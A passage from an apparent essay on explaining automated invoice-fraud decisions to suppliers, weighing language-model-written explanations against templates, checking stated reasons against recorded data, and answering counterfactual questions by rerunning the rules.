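| Recognising the items | The network misread a digit, so an old account looks new | Yes, because she knows she hasn't changed banks |
| Making the decision | A network decided, and the rule only imitates it | No |
| Selecting the content | The software omits a second rule that would also have caught the invoice | Only when her next invoice is caught too |
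| Wording | The model adds a reason about the amount | Perhaps, if she knows what she usually charges |
| Reading | She concludes that the company rejects all new accounts | Not without asking |

Only the wording error is new, since the others would also affect a bare list of rules. The first row shows the main benefit of named content, because a person with no technical training can dispute "your account is new" with her bank statement. She couldn't do much with "your invoice shows several signs of fraud", which a language model might write if it had no record to work from.

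Small error rates add up. If a model gets each statement wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, an explanation with five statements will contain at least one error about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). People who check the explanations don't catch every error, as the apparent mistake in the circuit experiment by Ai and colleagues showed.

The record makes some of these errors easier to catch automatically. The company could require the model to attach a recorded item to every reason it gives, and use ordinary software to reject any reason whose item is missing or has the wrong value. This check would catch the invented claim about the amount. It would be less likely to catch "slightly" where "greatly" would be fairer, or a sentence that gives two true facts and wrongly implies that one caused the other. Templates avoid most of these errors because the developers write every sentence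 in advance, but the text is stiff and each new subject takes more work. Templates still seem the better choice for a letter that a supplier may use to challenge a decision.

None of this helps if a large language model sorts the invoices directly, because a second model could then only put into words the rules of a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the large one.

Where the rules do make the decision, the software could also do the step that Nyberg and colleagues' participants could not. Suppose the supplier asks whether her invoice would be approved if she went back to her old account. The language model turns her question into a changed set of items, the rules run again, and the model reports the result. It should also show her the changed items, such as "bank account: old", so she can check them, because the model may have translated her question incorrectly.
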